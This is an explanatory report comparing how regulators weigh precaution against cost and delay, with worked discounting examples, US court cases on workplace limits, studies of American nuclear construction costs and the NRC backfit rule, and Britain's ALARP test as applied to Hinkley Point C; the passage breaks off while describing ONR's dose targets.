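# Investment, workable operation and precaution in the regulation of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and frontier AI

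## How regulators weigh precaution against cost and delay

Safety regulation sets the conditions a firm must meet to build, sell or run something that could hurt people. Governments have regulated nuclear power stations, airliners and medicines for decades, and in the 2020s legislators began writing rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of the older law is approval regulation, which bars a firm from using or selling a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it.

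Precautionary rules cost money and cause delay. Firms care about operational viability, meaning whether they can meet a requirement and still build, run and pay for the technology. Their lenders and shareholders require a yearly return, called the cost of capital, which rises with the risk they see, including the risk that a regulator will change the rules halfway through construction. Regulators weigh these concerns against the interests of people whom a reactor accident, an air crash or a bad drug would injure. Investors also have a stake in preventing such disasters, because one can ruin firms that had no part in it. Regulators usually have to decide before anyone knows how large the danger is.

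### Two ways of being wrong

A regulator ruling on a new product can err by allowing something harmful or by blocking or delaying something useful. Writers on drug regulation borrow the statistical terms "type I error" and "type II error" for these mistakes, but apply them in opposite ways. An article from the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre, uses "type 1" for approving a harmful drug, while the economist Walter Williams (2018) uses it for rejecting or delaying a good one.

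Medicines regulators can cause deaths by approving a dangerous drug or by delaying a good one. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a dangerous drug, families can name the product and the agency responsible. If a patient dies of a disease while a good drug awaits approval, nobody can be certain that the drug would have saved them. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay from the free-market foundation FEE, calls such deaths an "invisible graveyard". Politicians respond to the deaths they can see rather than to these. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, said in 1974 that he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug.

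Most writers who argue that regulators have an incentive to delay are critics of the FDA, and the existence of that incentive does not show how many people delay has killed. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* concedes an exception: AIDS patients were organised and vocal enough to make officials answer for withholding treatments. Some harms from permissive decisions also go unnoticed. A leukaemia caused by years of breathing a solvent at work is harder to attribute than a plane crash, because it looks like any other leukaemia. Regulators' incentive to be cautious is therefore likely to be strongest where harm is sudden and easy to trace.

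The errors also fall unevenly on firms. In *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting model a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does and can run public experiments before submitting it. When the experiments are short, bad approvals are more likely for large firms, which can experiment more cheaply, and wrongful rejections are more common for small ones. Long experiments reverse the pattern. Requiring more evidence can therefore change which firms suffer from mistakes as well as the number of mistakes.

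### Four decision rules

The precautionary principle is the view that serious possible harm can justify restriction before anyone has proved the harm. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out a procedure for applying the principle. Officials must identify a potentially dangerous effect, evaluate the science as completely as they can, and find that the size of the risk is still uncertain. Any restriction must be proportionate, consistent with similar measures and open to review as evidence comes in.

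The European Commission told officials applying the precautionary principle to compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, but to put the protection of health ahead of economic considerations. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, consumers must in most cases demonstrate that a product is dangerous. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions because they need prior approval, which treats a product as dangerous until the firm has done the scientific work to show otherwise. The Commission declined to make this reversal of the burden of proof a general rule, but authorities may shift the burden to the producer for other products case by case.

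Cost-benefit analysis compares a rule's costs with its benefits, usually in money, to decide whether to adopt it. The regulator normally has to make the case for the rule. The main benefit of a safety rule is fewer deaths, so the analyst needs a monetary value for preventing one expected death, called the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives that figure for analyses with 2025 as their base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At that value, a rule that costs $1 billion and has no other benefits must prevent just over 70 deaths for its benefits to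 equal its costs.

Governments change the monetary value they place on a life. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value a child's life at twice an adult's, and in February 2026 it went back to a single value. Legal Newsline's *Federal agency strikes Biden-era value of children's lives* reports that Lisa Robinson, a Harvard researcher whose work the agency had relied on, objected to the doubling because it implied that a person's value halves on their eighteenth birthday. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting any monetary value on the health benefits of cutting air pollution, because it said its old estimates conveyed too much certainty. Critics said the agency now valued life at zero. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) argues that the legal effect is smaller than the headlines suggested, because the Clean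 Air Act already has the EPA set limits without weighing industry's costs against monetized health benefits. That is a fair point about the statute, but a published analysis that gives costs in dollars and benefits in tonnes of pollution will make almost any rule look expensive.

A rule can sometimes go ahead even if it fails a cost-benefit test. A regulation that the Department of Transportation issued in April 2026 requires officials to show either why a rule's benefits outweigh its costs or why the rule is warranted anyway (The National Law Review, *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement*, 2026).

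The third approach puts a continuing duty on the operator. Radiation protection requires exposure to be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), and British safety law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under both, the operator must keep reducing exposure or risk below the legal limit and be able to justify stopping. Cost can justify stopping, but in Britain only when it far exceeds the risk that the measure would remove, a test known as gross disproportion. This is awkward for investors because the duty has no fixed end point. If a better filter comes on the market next year, the operator must consider whether to install it.

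The fourth rule, protection as far as feasible, comes from American workplace law. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Secretary of Labor to set limits on toxic substances so that, "to the extent feasible", no employee suffers material harm to health. The courts settled the meaning of this requirement in two cases.

The first concerned benzene, a solvent and fuel ingredient that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had not found that 10 parts per million caused leukaemia. Its policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the limit. It held that the agency must first find that a workplace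 poses a significant risk, and may not leave industry to prove safety. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well be. He added that the agency did not need scientific certainty and could lean towards overprotection if reputable scientific thought supported its assumptions.

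The threshold can leave workers without an exposure limit. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the Secretary of Labor applied the benzene test in 1985 and found too little evidence of significant risk in cottonseed oil mills, even though the medical experts agreed that the dust there was more than a nuisance and unanimously recommended medical surveillance.

Once OSHA has shown a significant risk, cost matters much less. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981) concerned OSHA's limits on cotton dust, which causes the lung disease byssinosis. According to estimates before the Court, at least 35,000 current and retired mill workers, or one in 12, had the most disabling form of the disease. The limit for yarn manufacturing was 200 micrograms per cubic metre. OSHA expected 13% of workers to show at least the mildest grade of byssinosis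 at that level, compared with 25% at the 500 micrograms that industry proposed. It estimated the total cost at $656.5 million. The mills argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits. The Court disagreed. It held that "feasible" means "capable of being done", and that Congress had already struck the balance by putting workers' health above all considerations except those that make protecting it unachievable.

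So cost mattered only if it threatened the survival of the industry as a whole, and OSHA accepted that some marginal employers might close. The Court left open whether a rule that threatened a whole industry's long-term profitability could count as feasible. OSHA had estimates of $1.1 billion and $543 million for engineering controls in textile mills, and it chose the lower one, which assumed looser limits than the final rule for some operations. The Court accepted this partly because OSHA could not obtain the confidential industry data needed for a better estimate. Regulators often depend on the industries they regulate for evidence on cost, whichever of the four rules they follow.

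### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Economists have a more exact argument for precaution. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that someone could develop now or later. Development is permanent, and the value of the wilderness is uncertain but will become clearer with time. They showed that preserving the land for now has extra value because it keeps the choice open, even if the decision-maker is not averse to risk.

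Suppose a product has a 90% chance of yielding a gain of 50 and a 10% chance of doing permanent damage of 200. Launching it today has an expected value of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 = 25, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test. If the firm could find out whether the product is safe by waiting a year, it could then launch only if it is. Discounted at 8% for the lost year, that plan is worth 0.9 × 50 ÷ 1.08, or about 42. If the firm would learn nothing during the year, waiting would only reduce the expected value from 25 to about 23. Economists call the difference between 42 and 23, roughly 19, the quasi-option value, which is the value of the information gained by waiting.

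The argument for waiting depends on all of its assumptions. If the firm could withdraw the product and undo the damage, most of the advantage of waiting would disappear. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. But information often depends on use or testing. Some side effects of a drug appear only after many people have taken it, and regulators learn very little from a pause during which nobody runs tests. The OECD adds that investment and policy costs can also be irreversible, as when a firm buys equipment that has only one use. An investor who fears a change in the rules can then have the same reason to wait as the regulator.

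The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) made a broader attack in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. In its strong form, the principle places the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and demands regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein argues that this "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so the principle forbids them all. Refusing a reactor may keep a coal plant burning, and holding back a drug leaves patients ill. In his view, people who find the principle helpful are looking at only some of the risks.

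The objection succeeds against the strong form of the principle, but has less force against the Commission's version, which requires officials to examine the cost of inaction and accepts that doing nothing may be right. Campaigners had proposed another response to the objection before Sunstein wrote. edie's *Europe accused of undemocratic revision of the precautionary principle* reports that the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, paired a reversed burden of proof with a search for safer substitutes. If a good substitute exists, a ban need not replace one danger with another as bad. The risks of acting and of not acting are also seldom equal. Sunstein grants in a companion essay that it makes sense to pay to avert a small chance of complete disaster, and that one might read the principle as a plea for regulatory insurance.

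But insurance costs money, and a buyer has to decide whether the cover is worth the price. Defenders of precaution and of cost-benefit analysis are closer on this than their slogans suggest. They still disagree about who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive, and about how much weight to give a catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate. In economic models of how fast to develop AI, the answer likewise depends on the benefits that delay postpones and the chance of disaster that it removes.

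### What a three-year delay costs

The financial cost of delay is easier to calculate. A project might cost 100 today and earn 15 a year for 20 years, starting next year. Its net present value is the sum of those earnings, each discounted at the investors' required return, minus the 100. A positive value means the project returns more than investors require. If the owner has spent the 100 and approval then takes three years longer than planned, the same 20 years of income start late.

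| Yearly discount rate | Value if on time | Value if three years late | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | +123 | +104 | 19 |
| 8% | +47 | +17 | 30 |
| 12% | +12 | −20 | 32 |

With a cost of capital of 8%, the project is still worth building after the delay but keeps only about a third of its value. At 12%, the delay turns a sound investment into a losing one, and investors who foresee this will not fund it. Investors' fear of such delays may also push the cost of capital from 8% towards 12%, in which case the project loses value from both the delay and the higher rate.

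The timing of a delay matters as much as its length. If the three years pass before the owner spends anything, the whole project moves back. At 8%, its value falls from 47 to about 38, a loss of 10 instead of 30. An early refusal or demand for changes is far cheaper than the same decision after the plant is finished.

The delay is worthwhile only if the extra scrutiny prevents more expected harm than the delay causes. If the delay cost society the same 30, the scrutiny would have to cut expected harm by more than 30. For an accident that would cost 1,000, that means lowering its probability by more than 3 percentage points, such as from 5% to under 2%. Lowering it from 5% to 4% would cut expected harm by only 10.

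Society's loss is rarely the same as the investor's. While a power station stands idle, customers buy electricity from its competitors, so some of the station's lost income goes to them and the country loses only the difference in production costs. With a valuable medicine, society loses more than the maker. If a drug would prevent ten deaths a year, a three-year delay costs society about $426 million before discounting, at the Transportation Department's value of a statistical life, regardless of the maker's profits.

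The discount rate also differs, because an investor's 12% includes a reward for bearing the risk of one project, and a whole country can spread that risk more widely. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that US guidance from 2003 used 7% for effects on investment and 3% for effects on consumption. The Biden administration replaced both with 2% in 2023, and the Trump administration restored the 2003 guidance in 2025. At 3%, the delay in the example costs 19, so cutting the chance of the accident by just under 2 percentage points would justify it.

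Finally, most of the harm from an accident falls on people other than the shareholders. Shareholders in a limited company can lose only their investment and the income they expected from it, together worth about 147 in this example at a discount rate of 8%, while the accident causes 1,000 of damage. Reducing the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points is therefore worth 30 to society but less than 5 to shareholders.

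## Safety rules and the cost of building American reactors

American utilities in the 1970s often faced the most expensive kind of delay, which comes after the owner has spent most of the money. A utility needed two approvals for a nuclear plant. The regulator (the Atomic Energy Commission until 1975, then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC) first granted a construction permit based on a preliminary safety report. It then reviewed the application for an operating licence while the plant was being built. Builders could start work before engineers had finished the design, and the regulator could still ask for changes years later.

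American nuclear plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. Plants begun ten years later cost about nine times as much, according to the Institute for Progress's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Nearly everyone who has studied the figures agrees that safety regulation caused some of the rise, but they disagree about how much, and about what the public got in return.

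### From a new rule to a larger bill

Suppose the regulator learns that one fire could disable both a safety system and its backup, and requires more distance between them. Engineers have to redraw the layout. If a pipe must now pass through a steel beam that the factory has already made, workers cut a hole on site and reinforce the beam, or the designers reroute the pipe and disturb another part of the layout. Some crews tear out finished work while others wait, or move to another part of the site and come back later. A nuclear site can employ 5,000 construction workers, so waiting is expensive.

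Paperwork multiplies the effect. When two components clashed even slightly at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, which happened thousands of times, workers had to record the problem, refer it to an engineer and wait days or weeks for an approved drawing.

The longer schedule then adds interest. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) approximates the interest as half the construction cost multiplied by the number of years and the yearly rate. A $5 billion plant built over six years at 8% accrues $1.2 billion in interest. If a new rule adds $300 million of work and two years, the interest rises to about $1.7 billion, and the owner pays more in added interest than for the added work.

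Contracts made this worse by giving contractors little reason to economise. Nobody could fix the scope of the work in advance, so contractors worked on cost-plus terms, under which the owner repays whatever the contractor spends and adds a profit.

Regulators changed the rules often. The number of regulatory guides, which set out acceptable ways to design and build a plant, rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The count probably overstates the change, because some of the new guides explained existing requirements (Benson 2022, *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*). Some new requirements filled serious gaps. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault, and nobody wrote tornado requirements until another utility applied to build in tornado country.

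A 1980 survey of craft workers on nuclear sites found that they lost about 11 hours a week to waiting for materials and tools, 8 to crowded work areas and coordination with other crews, almost 6 to redoing work, and only 2.6 to waiting for inspectors. Changing rules could have caused some of the other losses too, but so could bad management, and the survey does not show how much each contributed.

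### What the cost records show

The most detailed attempt to trace the increase is *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It first examined the "overnight" cost, which excludes interest, of 107 American plants. Costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. An average across all plants could hide savings within particular designs, so the researchers looked separately at the four standard designs that American utilities had built most often. Costs rose in all four, and the first plant built was the cheapest of its design in three cases and among the cheapest in the fourth.

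That is evidence against expecting repetition alone to make reactors cheap. Industry guidelines assume that costs fall by about 6% with each doubling of capacity. However, plants of the same nominal design differed in their details, and regulators held later ones to newer rules, so the later plants were not exact repeats.

The researchers then divided the cost of one common Westinghouse design into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs made up 72% of the increase. These cover engineering, supervision, temporary buildings, payroll taxes and other support, but not the labour, materials and equipment that go into the plant itself.

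The 72% is not a measure of regulation, though people sometimes treat it as one. The final update of the government database behind the figures listed as causes the spread of safety rules, owners' reactions to them, rework, rigid quality-assurance requirements, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. Nobody has measured how much each contributed.

Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of safety rules on the cost of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. They modelled its direct cost from design drawings, material prices and labour hours, and found that it more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with work on site. About another 30% came from research and development, including a new Westinghouse design, the AP1000, with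 a steel shell five times as thick. The remaining 40% or so came mostly from site work that got worse for reasons such as late materials, rather than because of direct regulatory requirements.

The quantities and prices in this model come from records, but the researchers used their judgement to match each change to a cause, drawing on patents, journal papers and worker surveys. The 30% could be too low, because the thicker shell was part of a cooling system designed, partly for safety, to work without operators in an emergency. The figure is also weak evidence about the rest of the plant. The containment building's direct cost was only 3–4% of the total, and the building is the largest structure that has to meet nuclear safety standards. The Institute for Progress nevertheless cites the figure as if at least 30% of the whole cost increase came from regulation.

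Labour productivity fell much faster on nuclear sites than elsewhere. Across American construction, the amount of material workers installed per hour fell by about 14% over the period. On nuclear sites, it fell by 40% for steel and 50% for concrete between 1976 and 1987, with a sharp drop between 1979 and 1980.

### The plants caught by Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC paused licensing until February 1980 and brought in hundreds of new requirements, many of which applied to plants already running or under construction.

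Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus tried to measure the effect in a 2016 paper. Their data covered 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built, according to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear research group where Lovering and Nordhaus worked. American reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. In the institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, Nordhaus uses these results to argue that regulation played a very large part in the rise in costs, though he accepts that wages, materials and the lack of standard designs also mattered.

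The 2.8 figure comes from comparing plants finished before the accident with plants finished after it, so it includes the effects of everything else that changed. Interest rates rose sharply, electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had forecast, and some owners slowed construction because they no longer needed the power or could not raise the money. St. Lucie-2 in Florida was also under construction in 1979, yet its owner finished it in six years for $3,100 per kilowatt.

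A 1985 engineering estimate by the analyst Doan Phung, reported in *Economics of nuclear power* (Touran 2020), is far lower. Phung found that retrofits added about 28% to the capital cost of American plants. Three Mile Island accounted for 12% of the retrofit cost and other regulation for 50%. The remaining 38% came from changes the utilities chose to make to improve operations. The accident therefore added about 3% to capital cost, and all regulation, including the response to the accident, added about 17%. These figures count the modifications but probably miss much of the disruption around them, so they are likely too low, while the estimate of 2.8 times is likely too high.

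In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected most to the original paper's use of overnight costs, which exclude interest. Interest made up about 65% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1970s, compared with 35% a decade earlier, so overnight costs leave out much of what delay cost owners. Koomey and his colleagues also said that the French figures omitted €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs, that nobody had audited the South Korean figures, and that small demonstration reactors from the 1950s are a poor guide to large modern plants.

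Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics had confused several different things, including the trend in actual costs and the gap between estimated and final costs. These two differ because a plant can cost far more than its predecessor and still come in on budget.

Both sides agree that the Three Mile Island accident raised costs through new requirements. Koomey and colleagues add that it also raised them through longer construction and more interest, so including interest would make the jump after 1979 look bigger. Their main point is that the industry was already in trouble. Utilities had made 40% of all their reactor cancellations by then, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, estimates that costs rose 190% among reactors begun after 1967 and finished before the accident.

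Regulation could still have caused the cost increases before 1979. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the Atomic Energy Commission had to prepare its own environmental review of each plant. Licensing stopped for about 18 months. The Breakthrough Institute calculates that reactors completed under the rules that followed took more than two years longer and cost about 25% more. A 1980 study cited by the Institute for Progress attributed a 176% increase in plant cost between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation. However, a government report was already describing rising costs in 1968, and some of the increases affected every type of power station, as the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* notes.

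Investors paid for these increases, whatever caused them. The estimated cost of a group of plants in Washington State rose from $4.1 billion to over $24 billion. The utility cancelled most of them and defaulted on $2 billion of bonds.

### A better plant and a median one

Some American builders finished reactors faster and for much less money than others under the same regulator. A government cost database described two versions of a 1,144-megawatt plant entering service in 1987, with costs in 1987 dollars. The "better experience" plant, based on a small group of the cheapest plants, cost $1.456 billion before interest and took 72 months. The median plant cost $2.529 billion and took 98 months.

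Forsyth and colleagues modelled how the first plant could end up with the second's cost and schedule. At 4% interest, the cost gap is $1.31 billion, of which they attribute 47.7% to rework, 30.1% to low productivity, 18.2% to extra interest and 4.0% to late deliveries. They then divide responsibility for the gap and the 26-month delay among the parties that caused them.

| Who caused it | Share of extra cost | Share of delay | Main basis for the estimate |
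|---|---|---|---|
| Designers and managers | 40.6% | 27.8% | Assumed competence score; 1980 worker survey |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% | Assumed competence score; 1980 worker survey |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% | Rework left over after the other estimates |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% | Delay left over after the other estimates |

These shares are model estimates. The costs and durations of the two plants come from industry experience, and the workers' lost hours come from the survey, but dividing blame on the basis of these data requires many assumptions. Forsyth and colleagues set productivity at the median plant to 75% of the better plant's, a figure they took from a Georgia project in 2020–21. They chose competence scores for the designers and builders, then assigned all the rework those scores left unexplained to the regulator because the NRC often ordered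 design changes in that era. About 17 of the regulator's 22 percentage points come directly from that step. They acknowledge that designers would have caused some of this rework by starting with unfinished plans.

Forsyth and colleagues describe a 4% interest rate as very low for the 1980s. At 10%, interest makes up about 36% of the gap under their formula, and whoever caused the longest delays would be responsible for more of it.

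The comparison cannot measure the full cost of regulation. Both plants had to meet the safety rules of the time, so whatever those rules added to the cost of every plant is already in the $1.456 billion. The 22% attributed to the regulator applies only to the difference between a good project and an ordinary one. That difference still matters to an investor, because some owners built for 42% less than the median without any relaxation of the rules.

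### What the scrutiny bought

There is less evidence on safety than on cost. Benson counted the reports that operators of 115 reactors had to file between 1984 and 2020 when, for example, a reactor shut down unexpectedly or a safety system failed. He compared plants of similar age and size at the same time, adjusting for state politics and the experience of the plants' builders.

Reactors that had waited longer for an operating licence had fewer reports of such events, about 0.4% fewer for each 1% of extra review time. The average review took 21 months for licences issued before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and 82 months for applications filed after it. Benson estimates that an increase of that size is associated with 42% fewer reported events.

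He found no such relationship for the time spent reviewing construction permits. Heavy state intervention in licensing also made little visible difference to safety, although it was associated with waits about 9% longer. Some of the delay may therefore not have improved safety. The operating review may have mattered more because it covered a finished design and the operating limits for that particular plant.

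Benson does not claim to have shown that longer reviews caused the improvement. Most of the events were minor, and serious accidents are too rare for this kind of analysis. Because his method compares plants with one another, it also cannot detect the benefit of a rule that applied to all of them, such as the emergency cooling requirements of the 1970s. Reports from the same reactors fell by 97% between 1984 and 2020, a far larger change than he associates with licensing.

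The Breakthrough Institute accepts that some of the later rules may have made plants safer, but argues that any gain was marginal because nuclear power was already very safe. People living within 50 miles of Three Mile Island received an average radiation dose about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray, and long-term studies found no detectable effect on public health. These findings are good evidence that the containment building worked, but weaker evidence that the earlier rules were sufficient, because experts had thought a meltdown extraordinarily unlikely and one happened after relatively few years of operation.

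Reactor owners may also have benefited. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1985 and well over 90% by 2000. Touran attributes the increase partly to the improvements in quality and backup equipment. Changes of ownership may also have contributed. Benson found about 17% fewer reported events at plants that regulated utilities had sold or transferred to companies competing in the electricity market.

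### Vogtle and V.C. Summer

Two recent projects, at Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina, help test the claim that regulation is the main cause of high costs. Each called for two AP1000 reactors. Vogtle's owners expected to pay $14 billion and paid about $35 billion. At Summer the estimate rose from $9.8 billion to $25 billion, and the owners abandoned the project in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

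A safety rule did cause trouble at both. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse applied for approval of the design, the NRC required it to strengthen the building around the reactor against aircraft impact. By 2012 Vogtle's owners and contractors were in an $800 million dispute over delays in regulatory approvals. That sum is only about 4% of the final overrun of $21 billion, though it does not cover any later regulatory costs.

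Most of the documented failures were in engineering and management. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, summarises the US Department of Energy's account of Vogtle: components failed their tests 40–80% of the time and crews had to redo the work, prefabricated sections arrived late and incomplete, construction began before engineers had finished enough of the design, and the workforce had little experience after a 30-year gap. The engineering company Bechtel found similar problems at Summer, along with contracts that set the parties against each other. At both sites, workers placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the rate in industry guidelines.

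Some of these failures are still connected to regulation. The tests that components fail are often required by safety rules. Misplaced reinforcing steel delayed Vogtle by six months and Summer by four, and quality-control requirements account for an estimated 23% of the cost of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41% of the cost of structural steel. Earlier cost increases also helped cause the long gap in construction that left workers inexperienced. But even under stable rules, the drawings would have been unfinished and the sections late. Vogtle's second new unit cost less than its first, under the same regulator, because the builders had learned from their mistakes.

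Large projects that no nuclear regulator oversees also go over budget. Locatelli (2018), in *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*, cites a study of 245 large dams in which the average overrun was 96% and the median 27%. The evidence from Vogtle and Summer suggests that regulation was one of several causes of their overruns. The claim that regulation was the main cause fits the 1970s better, when the rules changed repeatedly and builders had to alter dozens of half-built plants to comply.

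### When the NRC may count the cost

A backfit is a new safety requirement that the NRC imposes on a plant already approved, under construction or running. Pielke argues that Congress should allow design changes during construction only if the NRC first finds a substantial hazard. Before the NRC recently overhauled its regulations, its backfit rule already set a related test, but with important exceptions.

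Those exceptions stem from a lawsuit over a version of the rule that the NRC adopted in 1985, which seemed to let it weigh costs in every backfit decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). US law requires every nuclear plant to provide "adequate protection", a minimum level of safety, and the court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it sets or enforces that minimum. The NRC may also require more safety than the minimum, and may consider cost when it does. The agency rewrote the rule in 1988, and the same court upheld the new version in 1989.

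Under the rewritten rule, before the NRC can require a backfit that goes beyond adequate protection, it must show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. It does not have to show this if the plant needs the change to provide adequate protection or to comply with rules that already apply to it. The NRC has never defined adequate protection as a single number, so an investor cannot be sure in advance which test will apply to a newly discovered problem.

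To compare costs and benefits, the NRC puts a price on radiation exposure. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a person-rem is one rem to one person, or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people. Adding up tiny doses relies on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. In its 2022 guidance, the NRC values each person-rem avoided at $5,200 in 2014 dollars, based on a value of a statistical life of $9 million multiplied by a 5.8-in-10,000 risk of fatal cancer per rem.

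Suppose a plant has 30 years left to run and a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that would expose the public to 5 million person-rem. A backfit that halves this chance avoids an expected 25 person-rem a year, worth $130,000. If the accident would also cause $20 billion in property damage, the backfit avoids another $100,000 a year in expected damage. The NRC counts all of this damage, even though federal law limits how much the operator would have to pay.

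A benefit of $230,000 a year for 30 years is worth about $4.5 million today at a discount rate of 3%, or $2.9 million at 7%. At either rate, the benefit exceeds the cost of a $2 million backfit but not of a $20 million one. Using the Transportation Department's value of $14.2 million for a statistical life would raise the benefit at 3% only to about $6 million. But if the accident is ten times as likely as the NRC thinks, the benefit at 3% is $45 million and the $20 million backfit is easily worth its cost. If the NRC decides that the plant needs the backfit for adequate protection, the owner has to pay the $20 million regardless of this calculation.

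## Hinkley Point C and Britain's test of reasonable cost

British practice could force a plant owner to pay for that $20 million backfit even if its benefit were only $4.5 million. The duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) describes how the nuclear industry applies the test of gross disproportion. At the upper risk level, where risk is only just tolerable, the operator may refuse a safety measure only if it costs more than ten times its benefit. At the lower level, which the regulator considers broadly acceptable, the operator may refuse if the cost exceeds the benefit. The owner of a plant at the upper level would have to install the backfit, because $20 million is less than ten times the benefit, or $45 million, while the owner of a plant at the lower level could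 decline.

John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading, wrote the review for the Prime Minister. Britain has not finished a reactor since 1995, and Hinkley Point C, under construction in Somerset, has become the standard example of what has gone wrong. Policy Exchange's *Expediting Civil Nuclear Power in the UK* puts its cost at £46 billion. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?*, the plant is £17 billion over budget and will generate nothing before 2031. Both think tanks put much of the blame on safety regulation, and the Adam Smith Institute would scrap ALARP altogether. It also counts about 7,000 design changes at Hinkley, though the total does not show how many resulted from ALARP.

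### When an operator may stop spending

The phrase "gross disproportion" does not appear in the Act. Judges introduced it, and Fingleton found their decisions inconsistent. In early cases they asked whether the time, trouble and expense of a precaution were disproportionate to the risk, and in some later ones they required gross disproportion. More recently, Lord Mance called the phrase "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording" in a Supreme Court judgment. Lawyers disagree about whether his comment is binding. Suppose a measure at a plant at the upper risk level costs £5 million and brings £1 million of benefit. With a factor of ten the operator must pay for it, but under a test of ordinary disproportion it could probably refuse.

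The factor partly makes up for the low value that British officials put on preventing a death. Fingleton's figures imply that the Treasury uses about £2 million, while the US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million. A factor of ten raises the British figure to £20 million, which is more than the American one. With a factor of one, it is far below.

Fingleton found that most operators defend their decisions with qualitative arguments and rarely compare costs with benefits. They present these arguments in a safety case, a document that explains a plant's hazards and how the operator controls them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses the safety case, partly by comparing it with "relevant good practice", the established standards and methods for controlling a risk.

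Operators are allowed to propose a different method, but many follow the regulator's guidance exactly because they expect an argument to cost more than the extra equipment. ONR recovers about 95% of its costs through fees, so a company that argues also pays for the inspectors' time. The latest plant can then become the standard for the next one, even if nobody has found a new risk.

### How ONR arrived at 0.02 millisieverts

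The upper and lower risk levels grew out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, the last British reactor to be finished. Its chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1987 that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power people should tolerate. The resulting framework has three bands: unacceptable, tolerable if ALARP, and broadly acceptable. ONR translates the boundaries between them into nine pairs of numerical targets. One pair covers the radiation dose to a member of the public from a plant in normal operation. The upper figure is the legal limit of 1 millisievert a year, and the lower is 0.02.

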